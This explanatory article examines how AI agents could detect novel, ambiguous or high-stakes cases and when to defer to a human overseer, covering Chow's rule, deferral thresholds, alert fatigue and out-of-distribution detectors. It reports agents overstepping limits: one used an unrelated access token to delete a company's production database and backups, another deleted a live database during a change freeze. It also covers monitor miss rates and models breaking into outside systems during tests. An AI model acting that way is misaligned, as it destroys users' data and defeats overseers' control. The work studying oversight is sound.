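# Detecting novelty and ambiguity reliably enough to trigger a request for human input

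## Why an AI system would need to know when to ask

Asking for human input is a safety measure for AI systems that act with little supervision. When the system meets a case that its instructions do not settle or its training did not prepare it for, it stops, asks a person (the overseer) and waits for the answer. Coding agents, in which a language model runs commands and edits files to finish a programming task, already do this some of the time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used a sample of 500,000 turns to classify the reasons why the company's own agent, Claude Code, had stopped work. The most common reason, at 35% of stops, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Another 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request, and 11% were to get approval before an action. Anthropic added that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments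 and may ask needless questions. Asking protects people only to the extent that the system, or a detector attached to it, recognizes when to ask.

### Why instructions leave gaps

People write instructions before they have seen the cases they will apply to. In the chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers cars, buses and motorcycles, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. Hart traced the difficulty to two handicaps, "relative ignorance of fact" and "relative indeterminacy of aim". The rule-maker did not foresee the toy car, and so never decided whether quiet in the park matters more than the child's pleasure. On this account, a cleverer reader would not help much, because the rule-maker has no settled intention for the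 reader to work out. Somebody still has to decide whether to allow the toy car. Rules of interpretation reduce the doubt but don't remove it, since they too use general words that need interpreting.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) made a parallel argument from economics in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*. A contract for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday looks complete, but the parties would not want it to hold if a hurricane destroyed the crop. Like people who draft contracts, designers of AI systems cannot think of everything, thinking of more costs money, and they do not know how to build in some of what they want. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concluded that errors in specifying an AI system's goal are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". They also noted that parties sometimes leave a contract incomplete on purpose, expecting someone with better information to fill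 the gap later. An AI system that asks its overseer similarly relies on someone else to fill gaps in its instructions. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to language models, which have far too many possible outputs for anyone to specify the right one in each case.

Not every case is doubtful. Hart warned against exaggerating the gaps in rules as well as ignoring them, and held that a workable legal system lets people apply most rules themselves and leaves the rest to officials. An agent should likewise handle most cases itself and ask about the rest. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), a test of whether agents ask for help when they need it, notes that using an agent that asks too broadly is slower than doing the work by hand.

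### An example: deleting the old test records

Suppose a company tells an agent to "delete the old test records" in its database. The agent may be uncertain which of two commands will remove the records and leave everything else intact. The instruction is also ambiguous, because "old" may mean more than a year old or left over from before the last software release. The case is novel if the company shares some of the records with another firm whose staff still rely on them, and nothing like that arrangement appeared in the agent's training.

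Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of a program's code. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, matched them against a pattern and issued a delete command, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. The company's engineers also list, as an ongoing risk, an agent mistaking a shared resource for a test resource.

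On April 24, 2026, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small software company, and its backups with a single API call to the cloud provider, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The agent had been doing a routine task in a test environment. When a credential did not match, it looked for its own fix and found an access token in an unrelated file, according to SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* (2026). The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that the outage lasted 30 hours. The failed credential was a good reason to stop and ask a person, but nothing made the agent do so. In July, a later model, Claude Opus 5, mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it, according to Antipov's *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил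 о своей ошибке* (2026). Backups restored only part of the data.

### From signal to action

A request for human input passes through five steps:

1. Signal. Some measurement of the case yields a number, such as the probability that the model assigns to its planned command, or a score for how far the records differ from those in its training data.
2. Threshold. A rule compares the number with a set value and decides whether to stop. The signal and the threshold together make up the trigger. The right value depends on what a needless question costs compared with a wrong deletion.
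3. Request. The agent halts and sends the overseer a question, with enough context to answer it.
4. Answer. The overseer works out what should happen and replies.
5. Action. The agent does what the answer requires.

Handing the decision over in this way is called deferral. Abstention is broader and covers any case where the system declines to answer or act, whether or not it tells anyone.

*A2H* (2026), a proposed protocol for messages from agents to people, follows much the same sequence. The agent calls for a human when the probability of its next planned action falls below a fixed value. Its message must explain why it is calling, what has happened so far and what the human needs to supply. The agent also sends a request when an action has irreversible effects, such as deleting a database, or when a run has gone into a loop or used up its allowed steps.

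Any of the steps can fail. In July 2025 an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, despite explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Fortune*. The agent did not have to recognize for itself that it should ask, because its instructions already required it to wait. *HiL-Bench* found a milder version of this failure in Claude, which detected uncertainty but did not act on it. Overseers are also scarce. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models several agents that share one human, who is available only intermittently and answers at most one question per period, so each agent's question delays the others.

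But a company can address these later failures by enforcing approvals in software, hiring more overseers or giving them better tools. Those measures don't help with a case that produces no signal, because no one is ever asked about it. If the trigger catches a share *r* of the cases that need a person, and the overseer settles a share *q* of those correctly, then asking resolves *r* × *q* of all the cases that need a person. If *r* is 0.6, 40% of those cases go ahead without anyone being asked, even with a faultless overseer. The signal must also come while recovery is still possible, for example before a delete command runs. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) calls this property earliness and treats it as something to measure in its own right.

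Current models fall short at this first step. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 instructions, some ambiguous, for placing pieces. Both models asked for clarification too rarely for the experiment to show that they asked on the right turns. Their expressions of doubt rose and fell with a measured uncertainty signal, but the signal was too weak to trigger them reliably.

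One alternative is to skip detection and require approval for every action on a list of dangerous ones, however confident the agent is. This catches some cases that no signal would, but it shifts the burden to the overseer, who tires of it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced one ordinary prompt with a plainly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had no projects of their own at risk, which may have made them careless, and Anthropic published the figures to support replacing the prompts with an automated check. Even so, we would expect to see this drop within sessions if people stop reading the prompts. Someone also has to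 write the list in advance, which brings back Hart's problem.

### Novelty, uncertainty, ambiguity and stakes

The database example shows four separate properties that can make a case hard, and no single detector would find them all. Novelty is a difference from the training cases that may change what the right action is, so an unfamiliar table name alone does not make a case novel. Uncertainty is low confidence, where confidence means the probability of being right that a model assigns to its answer or states in its output. An instruction is ambiguous when it has two or more reasonable readings that call for different actions. A related problem is underspecification, where the instruction leaves out information that the agent needs. The stakes are the harm that a wrong action would do and how far anyone could undo it.

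| Case | New to training? | Ambiguous? | Model's confidence | Stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar but uncertain: a routine clean-up on a scratch copy, where either of two commands might work | No | No | Low | Low |
| New but confident: the agent treats records shared with another firm as ordinary test records | Yes | No | High | High |
| Ambiguous but confident: the agent takes "old" to mean over a year old and considers no other reading | No | Yes | High | High if no backup exists |
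| Clear but dangerous: an order to delete one named customer table, with no backup | No | No | High | High |

A trigger that fires on low confidence would stop the agent only in the first of these cases, where it could most easily manage alone by reading the manual or trying a command on the copy. Catching the problem with the shared records requires a detector of unfamiliar inputs, and catching the ambiguity of "old" requires comparing possible readings. *A2H* blurs this distinction by calling its test for low confidence an "ambiguity trigger". An agent that is confident in one reading of an ambiguous order would pass that test and delete the records.

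Novelty and ambiguity also call for different responses. If the user never wrote down what they meant by "old", searching the company's files won't reveal it, while the user may not be able to answer a question about database commands. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* distinguishes ambiguity from ignorance in this way, and notes that asking people for facts they may not know wastes their patience. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents hold back when they should, expects an agent to ask about an ambiguous request, refuse a contradictory one and explain why, seek confirmation before an irreversible act that lacks good grounds, and admit when its tools cannot do the job.

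### How to measure a trigger

A trigger's recall is the share of cases needing a person that it catches, and its false alarm rate is the share of cases not needing a person on which it fires anyway. Claude Code's automated check is one example, although it mostly blocks an action and sends the agent to find another route, and turns to a person only after repeated blocks. In Anthropic's first published test, the check missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised, a recall of 83%, and its false alarm rate on 10,000 ordinary actions was 0.4%. The check's first stage, a more cautious filter, missed only 6.6% of the unauthorised actions but flagged 8.5% of the ordinary ones. The miss rates are rough because they come from only 52 cases. In most of the misses that the engineers examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly classed it as permitted by the user's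 words.

A trigger for human input depends on the discrimination of its confidence score rather than its calibration. Discrimination is how well the score ranks the cases that need a person above those that do not. Calibration is agreement between confidence and the share of answers that are right: of all the answers given with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. A score can be well calibrated without discriminating. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, give the example of a model that is right 60% of the time and attaches a confidence of 0.6 to every answer. Its calibration is perfect, but its confidence does not indicate which answers are wrong. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, adds the opposite case, a model that is right 80% of the time and reports 95% confidence when right and 60% when wrong. This model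 is overconfident on average, but a threshold between the two figures would send all of its errors, and none of its correct answers, to a person.

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. In studies of confidence, *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) explains, this is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen error. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yona and colleagues found values of mostly 0.70 to 0.85 in published work on factual questions. They simulated a model with a value of 0.71 that errs 25% of the time. To bring its errors down to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, the model would also have to withhold 52% of its correct ones.

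A single AUROC can also make a signal look more reliable than it is. One model in the *Atlas* scored 0.712 overall, but 0.889 on applied subjects and 0.485, no better than chance, on natural science. *System Switch* (2026) tested models on choosing commands in games. The model with the best overall score had high confidence on fights and doors, which it got right, and low confidence on exits and collecting objects, which it got wrong. Within any one kind of command, its confidence predicted correctness no better than chance (0.52). A trigger built on that signal could identify which kinds of command to refer to a human, but not which individual choices were likely to be wrong.

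### Pre-training and post-training

How developers train a language model affects both what is new to it and where its confidence comes from. In pre-training, the model processes a very large body of text and predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) from those before it. The training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually followed more probable. The resulting model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and many confidence signals are based on those probabilities. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant or agent. Developers fine-tune it on examples of good responses and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts answers or whole tasks and the procedure reinforces behavior that scores well. Gains in capability come increasingly from post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an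 article on the international scientific report of that name.

The two stages make it hard to say what training covered, because a case can be familiar from one stage and new to the other. Pre-training text very probably includes discussions of firms that share data, but the agent may never have had to delete data from a database that two firms share. Outsiders also cannot search the training data for a given case. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, published with the model in June 2026, describes a proprietary mix of public internet text, public and private datasets and synthetic data.

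## How reliable a trigger has to be

Moving a trigger's threshold to reduce misses increases false alarms, and vice versa, so "reliable enough" has no exact meaning until someone specifies how bad each error is. Engineers worked out how to do that in the 1950s for machines that recognize written characters.

### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow published a rule in 1957 for when a character-recognition machine should reject a character instead of guessing, and in 1970 analyzed the trade-off between errors and rejections. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, state the rule in general form. The machine should reject an observation when the probability of error given that observation is above a threshold. How harmful an error is relative to a rejection determines the threshold.

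For an agent, let *p* be the probability that its planned action is wrong, *L* the cost of a wrong action and *c* the cost of asking. Suppose for now that the overseer always answers correctly. Acting then costs *p* × *L* on average, while asking costs *c*. The agent should ask when *p* × *L* > *c*, that is, when

*p* > *c*/*L*.

If a wrong deletion would cost $10,000 to fix and a question takes $5 of the overseer's time, the agent should ask whenever the chance of error is above 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000. If the deletion would only remove a scratch copy that costs $20 to rebuild, the threshold is 25%.

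The rule assumes *p* is known, but an agent has only an estimate of it. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, proved that if a model's confidence is perfectly calibrated, 1 − *c*/*L* is the only confidence threshold that minimizes expected cost. They also proved that the expected cost rises with any constant bias in the confidence. If *c*/*L* is 1%, for example, the agent should ask when its confidence is below 99%. An agent whose confidence is two percentage points too high will keep acting until its real chance of being right drops below 97%, so it accepts up to three times the intended risk. Such biases matter most when the stakes are high, because the threshold is then very close to 100%.

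Designers can avoid relying on calibration by setting the threshold experimentally. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that Chow's rule depends only on which side of the threshold a case falls. If an error costs 1 and a rejection costs 0.2, the threshold is 0.8, so probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. Designers can therefore run the trigger on cases with known answers and put the threshold where the observed error rate reaches *c*/*L*. If that rate is 1 in 2,000, this takes a lot of data, because 2,000 labeled cases at that level of confidence would contain about one error. A single threshold may also not be enough. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain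 errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class.

Neither approach helps much with a case unlike any in the test set. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) notes that most classifiers learn only how answers depend on inputs. Their confidence therefore contains no information about how unusual an input is.

### Overseers who make mistakes

Suppose instead that the overseer decides correctly with probability *q*. Asking then costs *c* + (1 − *q*) × *L*, because a wrong answer does the same harm as a wrong action, and the agent should ask when

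*p* > (1 − *q*) + *c*/*L*.

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) derived this threshold for a model that can hand its task to a stronger model. In the deletion example, an overseer who is right 95% of the time raises the threshold from 0.05% to 5.05%. Nearly all of the new threshold comes from the overseer's 5% error rate, and the burden of asking a question has little effect on it.

The formula assumes that the overseer makes the decision independently. Many overseers only approve or refuse what the agent proposes, and their typical mistake is to approve something harmful. If such an overseer refuses a share *h* of the wrong actions and approves all the right ones, asking reduces the expected loss by *p* × *h* × *L*, so the threshold becomes *c*/(*h* × *L*). The paid testers in Anthropic's study refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. At that rate, the threshold is about seven times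 as high as with a perfect overseer.

An agent can also gather more evidence before deciding whether to ask. In Shaikh's model, the agent updates its estimate of success after every step and hands over once continuing would be worse, on average, than handing over. Extra steps take computing time but may settle the doubt without a question. Shaikh tested a simpler version, with a fixed threshold, on a small coding model that could pass problems to a larger one. At the same cost, handing over partway through gave better results than checking finished answers. Similarly, an agent unsure about deleting records can look up which programs read them before running the command.

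### Learning to defer

So far *q* has been the same for every case, but an overseer may be far better than the agent at some decisions and worse at others. In learning to defer, the system estimates where the overseer is better. If the overseer is right on case *x* with probability *q*(*x*) and the agent with probability 1 − *p*(*x*), the agent should defer when *q*(*x*) exceeds 1 − *p*(*x*) by more than *c*/*L*. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) uses a similar penalty for deferring, which adds a fixed amount for consulting the expert to a penalty for the expert's errors.

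Early methods estimated the confidence of both the classifier and the human and deferred to the human when the human's was higher, according to *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025). Later methods trained the classifier to be good at what the human was bad at. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, gave a method for jointly learning a classifier and a deferral rule from samples of the expert's decisions. Most of this work assumes that the person who provides the training samples also answers the questions later. That assumption would fail at a company whose overseers work in shifts.

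*L2D-Clinical* (Kondadadi and Ortega, 2026) tested the idea on sentences from medical case reports, where the task was to detect harmful drug reactions. BioBERT, a small language model specialized in biomedical text, could defer to OpenAI's GPT-5-nano. The paper measured performance by F1, which combines the share of real reactions found with the share of reported reactions that are real. BioBERT scored 0.911 alone and GPT-5-nano only 0.765, yet deferring 7% of the sentences raised the combined score to 0.928. Deferring a random 7% gave 0.903, below BioBERT's score alone. GPT-5-nano gave more false reports but found 95% of the reactions, against BioBERT's 88%, so it could catch some of the reactions BioBERT missed.

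However, learning when to defer added little. A plain confidence threshold scored 0.921, only 0.007 lower, and with 500 test sentences that difference could be chance. The deferral model learned only to predict BioBERT's errors, so GPT-5-nano's strengths affected it only through the choice of threshold. On a second task, classifying treatment outcomes, deferring 16.8% of cases raised the score from 0.887 to 0.980. But GPT-5-nano alone scored 0.967 on that task, and the correct labels were those on which two other large language models agreed, which may have favored it. Neither test involved a human overseer.

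Handing over a decision entirely can also waste what the agent knows. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) illustrates this with an artificial task where the right answer depends on two facts, one visible only to the machine and one only to the human. Even a perfect rule for choosing which of them decides leaves errors, because in some cases neither can work out the answer alone. In the example of the old test records, the agent may know which tables another firm reads, while the user knows what "old" means. Asking what "old" means lets the agent use both facts, but if it only asks for approval, the user has to guess which tables the other firm reads.

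### Rare cases and long tasks

Chow's rule concerns one case at a time. Over a stream of cases, the burden on the overseer depends heavily on the base rate, the share of cases that need a person. Suppose an agent takes a million actions, of which 100 need a person, and its trigger has a recall of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1%. The trigger catches 90 of the 100, but it also fires on 1% of the other 999,900 actions, which makes about 10,000 needless requests. Fewer than 1 request in 100 is for an action that needs a person. Answering all the requests at one minute each would take about 168 hours, or roughly four working weeks.

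That could still be worthwhile. The overseer answers about 112 requests for every real case, so with a perfect overseer the trigger is worth using if a wrong action is worse than having to answer 112 questions. But if the overseer expects half of the requests to be genuine, the false alarm rate would need to be about 0.009%, more than a hundred times lower. AUROC is a poor guide to whether a detector can work at such a low rate, because it averages performance over all false alarm rates, most of which are far too high to use.

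The table applies the same arithmetic to the two error rates Anthropic measured for Claude Code's automated check, as if every flag went to a person. The base rate of 100 in a million is an assumption.

| Trigger | Recall | False alarm rate | Cases caught | Needless requests | Requests per catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 90% | 1% | 90 | 10,000 | 112 |
| Claude Code's full check | 83% | 0.4% | 83 | 4,000 | 49 |
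| Its first stage alone | 93.4% | 8.5% | 93 | 85,000 | 911 |

A false alarm is also more likely in a long task. If each step has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 87% of 200-step tasks would have at least one (1 − 0.99^200). Keeping that share to 10% would require a false alarm rate of about 0.05% per step. In practice, false alarms tend to cluster, since an unusual but harmless setup can set off the trigger repeatedly. Clustering means that fewer tasks are interrupted, but the average number of interruptions stays the same. Claude Code limits interruptions by turning to the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

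Misses accumulate too. In a task with five steps that each need human input, a trigger with 90% recall catches all five only 59% of the time, again assuming the steps are independent.

In September 2026, Anthropic described a search for cases in which its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It scanned about 481 million transcripts, and a first stage flagged 9.2 million of them (1.9%) for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. At a minute each, one person would need more than 75 working years to read the flagged transcripts, so Claude reviewed them instead. The search found four incidents, made up of seven runs, and no others as severe. The first stage flagged about 1.3 million transcripts for each of the seven runs.

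The company already knew of all four incidents before this search. Finding them again is some evidence of good recall, but incidents that earlier searches had found may be easier to detect than ones nobody has noticed. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had overlooked a set of transcripts that contained the fourth incident. The scan also took place after the fact, whereas a live trigger has to flag an action before it happens, and any flag that an automated reviewer cannot settle has to wait for a person.

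### What frequent requests do to attention

People who receive many alerts tend to stop acting on them, an effect called alert fatigue. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians in New York who had received more than 1.2 million reminders about recommended care from their record system. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year.

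The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference, and responses to newly introduced reminders did not decline over the following months. Clinicians therefore seem to ignore reminders more because they get many at once and see the same ones repeatedly than because they are generally tired or the reminders are old. The evidence is observational, and ignoring a reminder is sometimes the right decision. But the evidence suggests that an agent should remember an answer and not ask the same question again.

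Users of coding agents go further and switch the questions off. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permission prompts or told the program not to ask again about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts disabled. Users do look harder at some requests. They rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission prompts. Part of the gap may exist because a plan gives users more to disagree with, but one question about a plan also replaces dozens about single commands.

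Because too many requests tire the overseer, a trigger with higher recall can protect people less. Suppose one trigger catches 80% of the cases that need a person and sends so few requests that the overseer settles 90% of the caught cases correctly. The overseer then correctly settles 72% of all the cases that need a person. A more sensitive trigger catches 95% of them but sends so many requests that the overseer settles only half of the caught cases correctly, and the total drops to 47.5%.

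### Accuracy against the share deferred

Researchers usually show the trade-off by plotting a model's accuracy on the cases it keeps against the share it defers. In *Fail Fast, or Ask*, Zellinger and Thomson (2025) measured such curves for three reasoning models on 500 of the hardest questions in MATH, a set of competition problems. They used the length of a model's reasoning as the signal, since models tend to reason longer when they are unsure. To defer 10% of the questions, they sent a human expert the 10% with the longest reasoning.

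Qwen3 235B, an open-weight model, got 2.8% of the questions wrong. When it deferred 7.5% of all questions to the expert, its error rate on the rest fell below 1%. The expert would answer about 37 questions, including at least ten of the 14 that the model would have got wrong. DeepSeek R1 improved more slowly, from 5.8% wrong to about 3% when it deferred 20%, and most of that gain came from the first 7.5%. OpenAI's o3 did not improve. Zellinger and Thomson suggest that OpenAI's methods for optimizing the reasoning process may have weakened the link between the length of a model's reasoning and its uncertainty. A team that tuned its trigger on Qwen3 and then switched to o3 would have sent the expert just as many questions without lowering the error rate.

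These results also rest on favorable conditions. Between 3% and 6% of the questions needed a person, hundreds of times the base rate in the worked example. The curves cover only the questions the model kept, and were calculated as if the expert answered instantly and was always right. Zellinger and Thomson warn that people may struggle with the same questions as the model, in which case an expert's average accuracy would overstate *q* on the questions that reach them.

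### Asking more often, and asking by stakes

A wrong deletion can do thousands of times as much harm as a question, and Chow's rule gives a very low threshold for asking when *L* is that high. This threshold suits a single decision with an attentive overseer, but applying it to every action quickly leads to too many needless requests. Using only the first stage of Claude Code's check, instead of the full check, would catch about ten more cases in the table and add 81,000 needless requests, or nearly 8,000 for each extra catch. If the added requests also make the overseer less attentive, *h* falls and the threshold at which asking is worthwhile rises. The testers in Anthropic's study refused about 5% of dangerous commands after 50 or more prompts, which puts that threshold at 20 times its value for a perfect overseer.

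A better response is to ask more often only where a mistake would be serious. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of Chow's rule in which the cost of rejecting can vary from case to case, and *L* can vary in the same way. Suppose 10,000 of the million actions are irreversible, including 80 of the 100 that need a person. On the irreversible actions, a sensitive setting with 95% recall and a 10% false alarm rate catches 76 cases and sends about 990 needless requests. On the rest, a strict setting with 50% recall and a 0.05% false alarm rate catches 10 cases and sends about 500 needless requests. Together they catch 86 cases with about 1,500 needless requests, compared with 90 cases and 10,000 needless requests for a single threshold. Only four of the 14 missed cases involve irreversible actions.

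This depends on the agent recognizing the stakes, which it can also get wrong. The agent that destroyed a live database in July had mistaken it for a test database, so it would have applied the lenient threshold. Software that labels live systems in advance is a safer source for *L* than the agent's judgment, at least for the systems that have been labeled.

Models also do not reliably adjust to stated stakes. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight language models decisions from real records, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel or a lender would approve a loan. The prompt stated how accurate a simple statistical rule was on cases of that kind. Each model made a prediction and then chose whether to act on it or escalate to a human. With no costs stated, GPT-5-mini escalated half the time at an accuracy of 53%. On the fitted trend, Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B would escalate more than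 half the time even at perfect accuracy. Neither size nor model family predicted a model's threshold.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then told two of the models that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating, which makes 75% the right threshold. Qwen3.5-9B made the correct choice 63.9% of the time, hardly better than its 62.0% without the information, and reached 78.8% only when it could also reason at length. GPT-5-mini went from 64.7% to 75.8%, and to 87.1% with more reasoning. Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of this calculation brought it to almost 100%, even on a kind of decision absent from the fine-tuning and with errors up to 50 times as bad as escalating. When the researchers removed the accuracy figure that the prompts had supplied until then, the fine-tuned model made up its own figures, and its share of correct choices fell to about 84%.

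## Detecting inputs unlike the training data

A model's estimate of its own chance of error can be far off when an input is unlike anything in its training data. Engineers therefore often compute a second score for how unusual the input is, and request human input when that score crosses a threshold. A method that produces such a score is called an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector. An input is OOD if it comes from a different source than the training data, and in-distribution otherwise.

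Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *AP-OOD*, give a formal version. An input *x* is OOD if

*p*(*x*) < *ε*,

where *p*(*x*) is the probability density of *x* under the training source and *ε* is a cut-off. Nobody knows *p* exactly, so detectors compute a substitute that should rank inputs in roughly the same order. This definition also takes in rare inputs from the training source itself. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, call those outliers or anomalies and reserve "OOD" for inputs from a different source.

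### Kinds of shift

A covariate shift changes what inputs look like but not which answers are right, as when a photo is noisy or characters are typed instead of handwritten. A semantic shift introduces a class that the training data did not contain, so every answer the model can give is wrong. An example is an airplane shown to a model that can only answer "cat" or "dog".

Only some of these differences call for human input. For the agent told to delete old test records, table names in Swahili would be a covariate shift, and the agent should ideally continue. Records shared with another firm are closer to a semantic shift, because the usual action would now be wrong. Li and colleagues point out that people usually want a model to handle covariate shifts, such as scans coming from several hospitals, and that developers design networks to give the same outputs despite these shifts. Those outputs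 are therefore a poor way to detect them.

Semantic shifts also differ in size. Far-OOD inputs differ from the training data in both subject and style, while near-OOD inputs closely resemble it. Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, tested detectors on both, using two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 language model. In the far-OOD tests, the familiar texts were posts from online discussion groups and the foreign ones included film reviews. An established method that compares two likelihoods, explained below, reached an AUROC above 0.99 in every reported far-OOD test. It scored between 0.73 and 0.98 in the near-OOD tests, where the familiar and foreign texts came from the same dataset and differed only in topic or in what the user wanted. Shaheen and Mendelson's own detector did worse on the far-OOD tests and scored 0.74 to 0.98 on the near-OOD ones.

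The shared test records would be a near-OOD case, since the database, the command and the record format are all familiar. A detector's results on far-OOD data are therefore weak evidence that it would catch these records.

### What the detectors compute

Many detectors began as additions to a classifier, a model that picks one label from a fixed set. The classifier's earlier layers turn an input *x* into a list of numbers, its features *e*(*x*). The last layer turns the features into one number per label, the logit *z*<sub>c</sub>, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

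*p*(*c* | *x*) = exp(*z*<sub>c</sub>) / Σ<sub>k</sub> exp(*z*<sub>k</sub>).

The simplest detector uses the largest of these probabilities, the maximum softmax probability:

*s*(*x*) = max<sub>c</sub> *p*(*c* | *x*).

If a model gives "cat" 0.97 and "dog" 0.03, the score is 0.97. If it gives them 0.55 and 0.45, the score is 0.55, and the detector flags the input as OOD if the threshold is above 0.55. The model cannot assign any probability to "neither", because the probabilities of the known labels must sum to 1. Li and colleagues report that this simple score remains competitive with the many newer methods.

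Mahalanobis distance uses the features instead. Engineers compute the average features *μ*<sub>c</sub> of each training class, and a covariance matrix Σ that records how much the features vary and which of them vary together. The score is the squared distance to the nearest class average:

*d*²(*x*) = min<sub>c</sub> (*e*(*x*) − *μ*<sub>c</sub>)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*e*(*x*) − *μ*<sub>c</sub>).

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ measures each difference against the usual spread. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10, and an input lies 5 units from the average on both. The first adds 25 to the squared distance and the second adds 0.25. With language models, engineers often fit one average and one covariance matrix to all the training texts, without dividing them into classes.

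Perplexity suits models that predict text. For a text of *T* tokens *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>T</sub>, it is

PPL(*x*) = exp(−(1/*T*) Σ<sub>t</sub> log *p*(*x*<sub>t</sub> | *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>t−1</sub>)).

A perplexity of 20 means that each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. The detector flags texts with high perplexity.

Ensemble disagreement requires several models trained for the same task. Their uncertainty divides into two parts:

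*H*(average prediction) = average *H*(each prediction) + disagreement,

where *H* is entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over the labels. If four models all give "cat" and "dog" 0.5 each, the total is 1 bit and none of it is disagreement. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the data and would remain however much data the models had. If two of the models are certain of "cat" and the other two of "dog", the average prediction is again 0.5 each and the total is again 1 bit, but now all of it is disagreement. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data, and in theory it should rise on unfamiliar inputs.

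### Why a likely input can still be foreign

Flagging inputs that have low likelihood under a generative model, which estimates *p*(*x*) directly, can miss novel inputs. Eric Nalisnick and colleagues, among others, showed by 2019 that these models can assign higher likelihood to unfamiliar data than to data like their training set.

An input can have a high likelihood and still be very untypical. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most likely sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads. Anyone who saw that sequence would still suspect a different coin, because nearly all sequences from the 60% coin contain around 60 heads. Each of those sequences is less likely than 100 heads, but there are vastly more of them.

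Li and colleagues add a more general objection. By Bayes' rule, the probability that *x* is OOD depends on the ratio *p*(*x* | OOD)/*p*(*x*), and a model of the training data supplies only the denominator. In their one-dimensional example, training data and OOD data follow normal distributions centered on 0 and 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the training data gives 1 and −1 the same likelihood, but the odds of being OOD are about 55 times higher for 1 than for −1. A model centered far to the left of 0 would describe the training data badly but separate the two kinds of data better.

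The likelihood-ratio method that Shaheen and Mendelson used as a baseline compares a text's likelihood under a language model fine-tuned on familiar texts with its likelihood under the original model. The original model roughly represents text in general, which the method uses in place of the unknown distribution of unfamiliar texts. This may explain why the method does well on far-OOD data, where text in general is a reasonable approximation of the unfamiliar texts.

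### The case against OOD detectors

Li and colleagues argue that no adjustment to the usual scores will make them reliable, because the scores measure something other than being OOD. For detectors built on classifiers, the argument goes as follows:

1. An OOD detector should determine whether an input came from a different source than the training data.
2. Training rewards a classifier only for telling its own classes apart. The classifier has no reason to learn what distinguishes those classes from everything else.
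3. Scores that use the outputs, such as maximum softmax probability, measure label uncertainty, which is doubt about which of the known labels fits. Familiar inputs can have high label uncertainty and foreign inputs can have low label uncertainty.
4. Scores that use the features, such as Mahalanobis distance, measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training data. A foreign input can have the same features as a familiar one.
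5. Both kinds of score therefore make errors that no formula or threshold can remove.

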